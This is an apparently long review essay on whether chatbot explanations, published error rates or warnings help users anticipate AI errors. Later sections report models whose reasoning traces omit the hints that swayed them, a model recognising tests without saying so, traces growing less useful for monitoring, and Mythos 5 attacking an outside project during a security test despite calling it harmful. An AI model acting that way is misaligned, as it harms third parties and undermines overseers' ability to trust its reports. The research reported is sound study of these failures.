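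Even with feedback, users learn about rare errors slowly from experience. A user who sees 20 right answers in a row can rule out only error rates above about 14% with 95% confidence. If the true rate is 1%, there is an 82% chance that the first 20 answers will all be right.

All the participants saw the saliency map, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped or hindered them. To find out, researchers would have to withhold the map from a random half of the people who received each introduction.

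### Guessing from one answer to the next

People often infer what else a chatbot can do after seeing it answer one question correctly. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this pattern of inference the human generalization function. The function maps one question and the model's answer to a person's belief about whether the same model would answer another question correctly.

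In an online survey, participants estimated how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The changes they did make followed a pattern that a small language model could learn. This predictor gave a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. An error on an easy question was especially likely to make people doubt the model on a hard one, while a right answer to the easy question had little effect.

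When a person answers one question correctly, it is sensible to expect them to answer related questions correctly too. Someone who can explain what Hume thought morality is based on can usually also say whether stabbing a man is worse than taking away a child's video games. But Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model of the time, got the Hume question right and failed a moral comparison like the one about stabbing. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. In both cases, survey participants who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

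Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well their performance matched people's expectations. If $b$ is the believed probability that an answer is right, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score for that answer is

$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b).$$

The weight $\alpha$ represents how bad it is to rely on a wrong answer. A person with $\alpha = 1$ should use the model whenever $b$ is above 50%, and a person with $\alpha = 99$ only when it is above 99%. With scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379).

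Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can induce false confidence when mistakes are costly. The evidence that they do worse than less capable models is thin, because the best score at the higher threshold was only 0.392. Almost the entire score at that threshold comes from wrong answers, which implies that people would give a wrong answer from any of the eight models a little over a 60% chance of being right. The beliefs also came from the predictor, not from people who had used these models, all of which are now obsolete. The more robust finding is that people's expectations were a poor guide to errors in every model tested.

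Other experiments suggest that people judge AI by human standards of difficulty. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI meant to spot people near railway tracks. A miss lowered the rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human would have seen the person easily. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which errors on "easy" tasks reduced people's estimates of an AI's accuracy more than errors on hard ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

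These habits strengthen the case for publishing failure rates. AI systems don't always fail where people expect them to, so users may not find the weak spots by asking a few questions of their own.

### Chatbots' answers about elections

Several organisations published failure rates for chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90% of the answers failed.

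A notice based on the first figure might read: "In a 2026 test, more than a third of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Check dates and places with your election office." It gives a recognisable group of cases, an error rate and an action to take. A developer could instead write that about 64% of answers had no factual error. Vicente and Matute have studied this choice of framing. The figure combines results from four chatbots, so a voter who uses only one may face a higher or lower error rate.

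The rate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated. The three figures don't contradict each other because they reflect different standards. But a voter who saw "36%" in one headline and "90%" in another couldn't tell that both came from the same test.

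Outsiders therefore need to see the questions and the marking scheme as well as the result. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded to Forum AI's study by asking to review the underlying data. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, hoped the study would lead developers to give news questions a higher priority. If developers respond this way, a published failure rate can make a system safer even if most users never read it.

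### Systems without a fixed error rate

Critics can object that a general-purpose model has no single error rate to publish. Unlike a mole classifier, which does one job, a chatbot answers questions about anything, so its average error rate depends on what people ask. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of cooking questions and 25% of voting questions wrong. Someone who asks nine cooking questions for every voting question will see an error rate of 4.3%, and someone who asks equal numbers of each will see 13.5%.

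This is a good argument against a single headline number, but not against behaviour descriptions, which give a rate for one kind of question. The rate should also come with the details that affect it. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), names the model versions it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. It used the developers' default consumer models, with 15 ordinary questions and five about disputed claims for each state, and examined whether answers got worse in Spanish. A Spanish-speaking voter could learn more from such a breakdown than from an overall average.

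Frequent changes are a harder problem, because an update can improve a model and still hurt its users. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good as the first on every question. But if it replaced the first, a user who had asked only arithmetic questions might assume that it can do all three. If she then asked equal numbers of each, her error rate would rise from zero to a third.

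Cabrera and colleagues suggest releasing new behaviour descriptions with each version, so this user would know about single-variable calculus before she relied on it. This is more practical for common failures than for rare ones. If a chatbot gets about a third of voting questions wrong, 100 test questions are enough to estimate the rate to within about 9 percentage points, and a developer can rerun them automatically for every release. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous answer occurs less than once in 1,000 questions, the developer would need about 3,000 test answers, none of them dangerous. Someone would have to mark all the answers again after the next update.

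## Whether an explanation contains information about risk

A record of a system's failures takes repeated work to keep up to date, while an explanation comes with each answer with little extra work. But the explanation, taken at face value, doesn't contain the same information. A chatbot's paragraph on why two carts move off together after a collision doesn't include the chatbot's error rate in physics, the harm a mistake might cause, or the other kinds of questions the chatbot tends to fail.

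Defenders of explanations can reply that an explanation can be evidence of risk without describing it, as smoke is evidence of fire. If wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations, a reader can learn something about the risk of error from the quality of the explanation, and how much they can learn can be calculated.

### What a sound-looking explanation is worth

Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong, and its explanations look sound for 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, 855 of the 900 right ones and 80 of the 100 wrong ones would have sound-looking explanations. So 80 of the 935 answers with sound-looking explanations would be wrong. That is an error rate of 8.6%, only slightly below the 10% rate for all answers.

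If just 20% of wrong answers got a sound-looking explanation, there would be 20 wrong answers among 875, and the chance of error would fall to 2.3%. Both results follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If $e$ is the error rate, and explanations look sound for a share $s_r$ of right answers and $s_w$ of wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{looks sound}) = \frac{e\,s_w}{e\,s_w + (1-e)\,s_r}.$$

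The table also shows the chance of error when the explanation looks unsound, and how well a reader discriminates between correct and incorrect answers by accepting only those whose explanations look sound.

| Wrong answers with a sound-looking explanation | Chance of error if it looks sound | Chance of error if it looks unsound | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% | 15 points |
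| 20% | 2.3% | 64% | 75 points |

In both rows, an explanation that looks unsound is more informative than one that looks sound. Even in the first row, an unsound-looking explanation triples the chance of error. But only 65 of the 1,000 answers have one, and a reader who rejected all 65 would still accept 80 of the 100 wrong answers.

On the evidence so far, real explanations are closer to the first row. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost equally good. If 10% of an AI model's answers were wrong, the acceptance rates in Palod and colleagues' exam study would mean that 7.4% of accepted answers were wrong for people who saw a reasoning trace, compared with 9.1% for people who saw only the answer. Both studies used questions that were hard for their participants, so people might do better on familiar subjects.

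The calculation needs an error rate and two shares, and the explanation contains none of these numbers. Suppose the same chatbot gets 40% of questions about voting wrong. Even if only 20% of its wrong answers come with a sound-looking explanation, an answer with such an explanation has a 12% chance of being wrong, not 2.3%, though the explanation looks just as good. A reader therefore needs something like a behaviour description to know how likely an answer with a sound-looking explanation is to be wrong.

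### Predicting a model's behaviour on new inputs

An explanation might also help by revealing a rule that applies to other inputs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake by Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google. When asked about a short program, the model gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function had two inputs named "max" and "min" but didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

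A programmer who knew this would double-check Gemma's account of any function whose input names suggest a range. This is knowledge about risk, because it identifies cases where the model is likely to fail. But it came from experiments on the model, which cost one or two dollars per investigation, not from an explanation that Gemma gave its user.

A model is simulatable if a person can predict what it will do with new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation made models more simulatable. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, or predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics predicted the models' outputs before and after seeing explanations. In one version, the students studied 16 explained examples and then made predictions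 about different ones. In the other, they saw an input with its explanation and predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input.

Only two of Hase and Bansal's 20 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect. LIME, a method that lists influential features with weights, improved predictions on the census data by about 11 percentage points (95% interval 2 to 20). Explanations based on a similar known case improved predictions about edited inputs by about 10 points (1 to 18). Combining the methods had no clear effect. With 20 comparisons, one or two could have reached significance by chance, and the intervals for the others are wide enough to include moderate benefits.

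One of their examples shows why an accurate explanation may not help readers predict the next case. A model had classified a review that began "A bittersweet film" as positive, and according to the explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough to make that result likely. When the opening was changed to "A teary film", the model switched to negative. Readers could not have predicted this from the explanation, because it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

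People's ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would get the next case right. This is another reason not to measure an explanation's value by asking users whether it helped.

Explanations written by language models have produced a similar pattern in people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asked them to predict its answers to altered questions, for example about a sports car. The volunteers then saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and predicted again. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

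Such a small gain in accuracy could be due to chance or to seeing the same questions twice, since no group predicted twice without an explanation. Seeing the questions twice might also account for some of the added confidence. Still, if explanations increase confidence this much and accuracy this little, they make people worse calibrated about the model.

The volunteers' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the altered question, and badly when it contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to that question. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly thought this showed how GPT-4 would answer a question about police officers.

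The most favourable results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on tasks such as judging from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted what each model would conclude about a similar patient. Seeing the tested model's explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, removing 11% to 37% of their errors.

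A model's own explanations were also more useful than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests the explanations contained some information about the model itself, not only about heart disease.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, when the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. But it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

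The larger gains may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth also had language models make predictions, and explanations improved accuracy by about 15 points for a strong model, 30 for a weak one, and 2 for the volunteers. On the questions both answered, the model's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time. So an explanation can contain information that a language model can extract but most people don't.

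### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

A user could predict a model's outputs perfectly and still not know its risks. For example, someone who knows that a credit model rejects everyone with less than a year in their job can predict all of those rejections. To know how often the rejections are mistaken, they would also need to know how many of the rejected people would have repaid.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues separated the two abilities in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Across their experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants could see how it calculated its estimates while others saw only the estimates.

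People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates, but no more inclined to follow them when doing so would have helped. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, such as the price it gave an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people following the calculation may have paid less attention to the apartment's unusual features.

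This result weakens the case for using simulatability as a test of risk knowledge. Participants in Hase and Bansal's study and in Hong and Roth's study predicted what the model would say but did not have to judge whether it was right. Such studies can show that an explanation contains information about a model, but not that users will recognise the model's errors.

### Whether explanations describe what caused the output

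A rule that someone takes from an explanation will predict the model's behaviour only if the model follows something like that rule. Faithfulness therefore matters more for anticipating future errors than for checking one answer.

The usual test is to plant a hint in a question and see whether the explanation mentions it. If the model gives the hinted answer only when the hint is present, the hint changed its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues used a version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In the worked examples before each question, they reordered the options so that the right answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model then picked "(A)" more often, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

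Models that write a long reasoning trace did better, but still usually left out the hints that changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so a reader who takes length as a sign of honesty would be misled.

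Users often give hints by accident. Someone who writes "I think it's just a sprain, is that right?" may get an answer that depends on the suggestion, with reasoning that appears to reach it independently. They could not tell from the reasoning that their wording had made an error more likely.

Those models are now well out of date, and newer results are mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which models had to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models more often found edits that worked. However, one prompting method made the edits smaller and closer to what people would choose while making them less faithful. A developer who refined explanations by asking people which ones they found convincing could also make them less faithful.

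Karvonen and colleagues also ran their automated experiments on models with visible reasoning traces, and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the trace. Traces may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that traces from GPT-6 Astra are less useful for monitoring than those from the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

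Tests with planted hints can also overstate how well a method works. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Hase and Potts in which a method of training models to give faithful explanations gained 35 points on questions with hints but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

Even a faithful explanation can leave out a risk, because a single output usually has several true explanations. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant that a higher income, ten more years in the job and a smaller loan would have led to approval. The bank does not disclose that being a man would also have led to approval, so the applicant gets a true explanation without learning about the model's most serious fault.

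### Can a language model explain itself at all?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that we shouldn't hope for language models to explain their own answers faithfully. A model generates an explanation the same way it generated the answer, by predicting one word fragment after another. For the explanation to reflect what caused the answer, the model would need access to facts about how it produced the answer, such as which of its parameters and internal values mattered. Sarkar holds that it has no such access. He calls the explanation an "exoplanation", since it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

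His main example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyer treated this reply as a check on the first answer, but it was another output of the same kind and just as likely to be wrong.

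"Cannot" is too strong, though the example is a good warning. A model uses the same parameters to explain an answer as it used to produce it, so whatever made it favour one feature of a patient's description may also lead it to mention that feature. In the usual design, it can also draw on internal values from earlier in the conversation while writing the explanation. The advantage Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations would be hard to account for if those explanations were unconnected to the causes of its answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, and the models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

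Sarkar concedes that exoplanations can be useful. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula, the user needs to know what the formula does and has little use for an account of the model's internal workings. An explanation can be wrong about why the model wrote the formula and still let the user test whether the formula works. The lawyer could also have tested ChatGPT's reply by searching Westlaw, which would have revealed the error.

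This reply works for single answers, as Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability would suggest. In terms of Bayes' rule, a wrong answer that has to come with a checkable claim will seldom pass the check, whatever the model's real reasons were. But the reply doesn't extend to the system's risks in general, because a user who has confirmed that one formula works still knows little about when the next one will fail.

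Asking the model directly whether what it is about to do is harmful may not solve this problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer can be a poor guide to what the model does. During a security test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack a software project run by people unconnected to the test. The researchers replayed the situation in simulation and added more and more evidence that the target was a real outsider. With more evidence, the model more often said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked just as often as it had with less evidence.

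The model answered the question and did the task in separate runs, so the mismatch does not show that it was lying. It may apply its training differently when answering a question than when working through a long task. Either way, the model's statement that an action is harmful did not predict whether it would take that action.

### Explanations drawn from a model's internal activity

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can try to read its internal activity instead. Language models represent their input as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that translates activations into text. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards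 the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first model to include information from the activation in its description.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped to identify cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. However, the tool's training does not directly reward faithful or even readable descriptions, so a description might help to reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a reader.

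Karvonen and colleagues tested this tool and two others that read activations. They gave a strong language model a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour of the model in the conversation. None of the three tools improved the language model's predictions. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. For the changes that did alter behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions gave a cause and its effect in only 0.6% of cases.

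The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where an investigator had to find a hidden quirk that researchers had trained into a model. They may have helped there because such training leaves an unusually clear trace. The models that Karvonen and colleagues studied were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones. But their test is closer to what a user needs to know, which is what would make the system behave differently.

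Anthropic nevertheless treats methods of this kind as a growing priority. Lindsey argues in a December 2026 update that improving, evaluating and deploying techniques that inspect activations directly is more urgent because models' written reasoning may become less revealing. These techniques are currently tools for specialists, and nobody appears to have tested whether their output helps ordinary users anticipate errors.

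### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Most studies so far measure either whether people accept a given answer or whether they can predict a model's next output. A decisive experiment would test whether explanations of some answers help people predict the model's errors on other questions.

Researchers could choose a chatbot whose error rate they have already measured on several recognisable kinds of medical question. Participants would first read 40 questions with the chatbot's answers, including errors at their normal rate. Random assignment would put each person in one of four groups:

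- answers only;
- answers with the chatbot's own explanations;
- answers with explanations of the same answers by a different model;
- answers with a short behaviour description.

Everyone would then see new questions without answers or explanations, and estimate the chance that the chatbot would get each one right. They would also estimate its overall error rate, name the worst likely consequence of an error, and say what they would do to avoid it. Researchers could score the estimates for single questions by AUC, compare the estimated error rates with the measured rate, and ask doctors to judge the consequences and precautions.

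If explanations contain usable information about risk, the second group should do better than the first on the new questions. If the third group does as well as the second, the benefit comes from learning about medicine rather than about the chatbot. The fourth group would show how much people can learn when someone tells them where the system fails.

Hase and Bansal's precautions would be worth keeping, especially separating explained examples from test questions and requiring a prediction every time. They also made right and wrong outputs equally common. The test questions here could do the same, because AUC does not depend on the error rate, but the first stage would need to show people errors as often as they really occur. Using separate groups would remove a doubt about Hong and Roth's results, which may have been affected by people taking a second look.

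The experiment would need about 210 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 in average AUC, assuming individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.11.

Researchers should also give the same material to a strong language model and ask it for the same estimates. If the explanations improve the model's estimates but not people's, they contain information about where the chatbot fails, but in a form that people can't use, and better presentation might help. If they improve neither, they probably contain little of this information, and rewording them would not add any.

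## Whether risk warnings make users more discerning or only more wary

A risk warning can make people more wary without making them more discerning, so that they reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. An explanation that only persuades fails in the opposite way, by making people accept more of both.

Few tests of warnings can show whether people become more discerning or just more wary, because many measure only people's attitudes. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts studies by whether they measured scepticism, checking or reliance. A warning can increase scepticism without changing checking or reliance.

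### Risk cards about health questions

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether detailed warnings do more than the notice chatbots usually display. They randomly assigned US adults to five groups and analysed answers from 500 of them. The baseline group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below a simulated chat. The other 384 first read cards that each named and explained a risk of language models and gave an example of a bad answer to a health question. In one example, someone asks how to prepare for starting a family with their partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

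Two of the four card groups read about general risks, and two read about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read cards about why models fail, for instance because they generate text by probability. Everyone then read five chatbot answers (on diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating) and completed a trust questionnaire.

Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the baseline group and 2.73 among people who had read cards, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations (95% interval 0.24 to 0.66). Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. Adding the causes had a borderline effect (0.21 standard deviations, p = .071).

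Zhou and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in deciding when to use a chatbot for health information. They expected the cards to raise this confidence, but it averaged 3.85 with cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither the health-specific content nor the causes measurably affected confidence.

It isn't clear that confidence should have risen. Someone who learns that a chatbot can fail in unexpected ways has good reason to feel less sure about when to use it. More confidence is an improvement only if people's decisions are good, and the study did not measure how good they were.

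Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot, and how comfortable they would be using traditional search, for five kinds of task. The table shows how much the cards reduced their preference for the chatbot.

| Task | Fall in preference for the chatbot (standard deviations) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Managing an impairment or condition | 0.30 | .008 |
| Medical questions | 0.29 | .006 |
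| Therapeutic support | 0.25 | .055 |
| Healthy lifestyle | 0.11 | .441 |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | .596 |

Companionship was the only task for which people consistently preferred the chatbot, and the cards hardly changed that. But the 95% intervals for the five tasks overlap, so the cards' effect may not differ between tasks. For medical questions, the cards may also have added to caution that people already had. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, some with confidence labels or sources. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever label they saw.

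The cards affected people differently depending on how much they knew about AI, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two quiz questions. In the baseline group, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and felt most confident about when to use them. The cards lowered trust more among people who knew little than among knowledgeable people, which narrowed the gap in trust. Confidence rose only among knowledgeable people and fell among people who dislike effortful thinking. These three effects come from ten exploratory tests, and only the one linking knowledge to the change in confidence (p = .001) would remain significant after a standard correction for running ten tests.

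Zhou and colleagues describe the narrower gap in trust between users as a correction of miscalibrated trust. But nobody graded the five chatbot answers, so the study can't show whether users' trust moved closer to the level the chatbot deserved. In *The Decision to Verify*, lower trust was associated with better results only when the chatbot was wrong, and the same could be true here. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether people relied on the chatbot appropriately, so their results can't show whether users became more discerning or only more wary.

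The baseline group also skipped the card exercise, in which the other participants rated each card's importance and wrote down their reflections. Some of the fall in trust may come from spending several minutes thinking about failures, regardless of the cards' content. This objection applies less to the comparison between health-specific and general cards, because both groups did the exercise.

Zhou and colleagues also did not fully test the mental models approach, which starts with interviewing the audience. They instead took the risks from two academic taxonomies written for specialists. They tested two recommendations from risk communication, making a message relevant and explaining how the hazard arises, but did not test whether it helps to find out first what readers believe.

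Participants' written comments suggest what interviews might have found. One person thought the examples were worse than their own experience, and attributed the difference to paying 20 dollars a month for ChatGPT. Another took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Many resolved to verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. The cards mostly described threats, but Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also included advice on how to respond.

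### Warnings about a biased diagnostic aid

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) measured which of an AI's suggestions people accepted. Participants played doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue image had more dark or more light cells. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 images. It was right on 50 and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

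The first experiment had 175 students. One group was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another was told that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The AI was actually wrong 16.7% of the time. The middle columns below come from the published error rates for each type of image.

| Information given | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Discrimination | Estimated error rate |
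|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 98% | 85 points | 27.3% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 99% | 79 points | 35.0% |
| None | 29% | 99% | 70 points | 22.3% |

People who read "20% wrong" accepted wrong advice significantly less often than the uninformed group in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. No other difference between groups in accepting wrong advice was statistically significant, including those between the "80% correct" group and the other two.

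Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that emphasising errors protects people better than emphasising accuracy. Their data don't establish this, and earlier studies they cite disagree about whether framing matters. Lacson and colleagues found that the framing of a system's reliability changed how people used it. Kim and Song found that people accepted less advice when they received a performance figure, but that framing the figure as errors or successes made no difference. Publishing an error rate therefore has better support than any particular way of wording it.

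The warnings in the first experiment seem to have made participants more discerning, since the warned groups rejected almost no additional correct advice. But the task was easy. Participants could see which colour was more common, so a second look exposed the AI's mistakes and did little harm when the AI was right. A patient who takes a second look at a chatbot's advice about a drug may still be unable to tell whether it is right.

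In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online did the same task, but the AI was weak on a different set of images. Half read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. Those who read it accepted 17% of the wrong advice, compared with about 30% for those who didn't. They again rejected hardly any more of the right advice. The warning's effect across the AI-assisted and unassisted phases was statistically significant (p = .005).

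The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group who worked without AI. Warned people accepted 32% of the wrong advice and unwarned people 35%, which is not a significant difference. People without AI made errors on only 4% of the same images. On one difficult set of images where the AI's advice was right, it cut errors from 13% to between 3% and 5%. But across all 60 images, people made mistakes about 6% of the time with the AI and 3% without it.

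The AI's influence also lasted after it was switched off. Warned people now made errors on 15% of the kind of image the AI had got wrong, compared with 24% for unwarned people and 6% for people who had never had the AI. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning reduced the lasting bias, because only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI. However, the direct test of the warning is to compare the warned and unwarned groups, and their error rates did not differ significantly.

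### Knowing the error rate and acting on it

The uninformed students in the first experiment estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, but they also accepted its wrong advice most often.

How often people accept advice is a poor measure of calibration because it can hide how much wrong advice they accept. The uninformed group accepted about 87% of all recommendations and the "20% wrong" group about 84%, when 83% were right. Both groups look well calibrated, yet one accepted more than twice as much wrong advice as the other. "Calibrated" is therefore best used only for beliefs about how often a system errs. Appropriate reliance, under the definition Raees and Papangelis use, requires more than calibrated beliefs, because people must also tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

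The gap could arise partly because an error rate alone doesn't show which recommendations to reject. That can't be the whole explanation here, because participants could see the answer in the image. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow advice they doubt to avoid being held responsible for contradicting it.

The gap may also be smaller than the group averages suggest. Participants estimated the AI's error rate after the task, so some may have recognised its mistakes only once they had stopped receiving its advice. In the third experiment, people who accepted more wrong advice also tended to think the AI was more accurate (a correlation of 0.37), so individuals' beliefs and behaviour were related even though the group with the best average estimate behaved worst.

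Interviews offer a more direct example of people who doubt an AI and use its output anyway. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners made charts with ChatGPT. Several said they distrusted it, including one who said it could get "pretty big things wrong", but they rarely checked its work.

Advice can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise have declined. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five experiments in which participants could decline to answer a question. Those with access to AI advice almost never declined, although the advice was usually wrong. When participants were not paid for accuracy, those with AI advice were right 27.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for those without it. Much of the effect remained when they were paid small amounts for accuracy. A warning that only tells people to be careful has to counteract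 this tendency to answer.

### Disclaimers on chatbot answers

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants already knew that language models make things up, and 68% said they had experienced it. Most of them would learn nothing new from a generic disclaimer, but it might remind them of what they know when they need it. The general warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment probably worked as a reminder, since it gave no information about where that AI would fail.

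Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a disclaimer on both right and wrong advice. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the user's full situation. Unlike the usual notice, this reminder includes both a reason to doubt the advice and an action to take.

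To separate wariness from discernment, it helps to borrow a method from signal detection theory, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies to people's use of AI advice. The theory assumes that people have some sense of how likely a piece of advice is to be right and accept it when that sense passes a threshold. If $H$ is the share of right advice a person accepts and $F$ the share of wrong advice, then

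$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means more discernment, and a higher $c$ means more wariness. Unlike discrimination in percentage points, $d'$ should stay the same when people only move their threshold.

The table applies these formulas to Bo and colleagues' results for cases in which people initially disagreed with the advice. For the jars, advice is "right" if it would have improved the person's estimate, and accepting it means moving more than halfway towards it.

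| Task | Disclaimer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | No | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Logic | Yes | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Jars | No | 80% | 61% | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| Jars | Yes | 74% | 53% | 0.57 | −0.36 |

The disclaimer made people warier but no more discerning on the bean-jar questions. It seems to have made them considerably more discerning on the logic questions. A plausible reason is that people can test the chatbot's argument by rereading a logic question, but they can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar.

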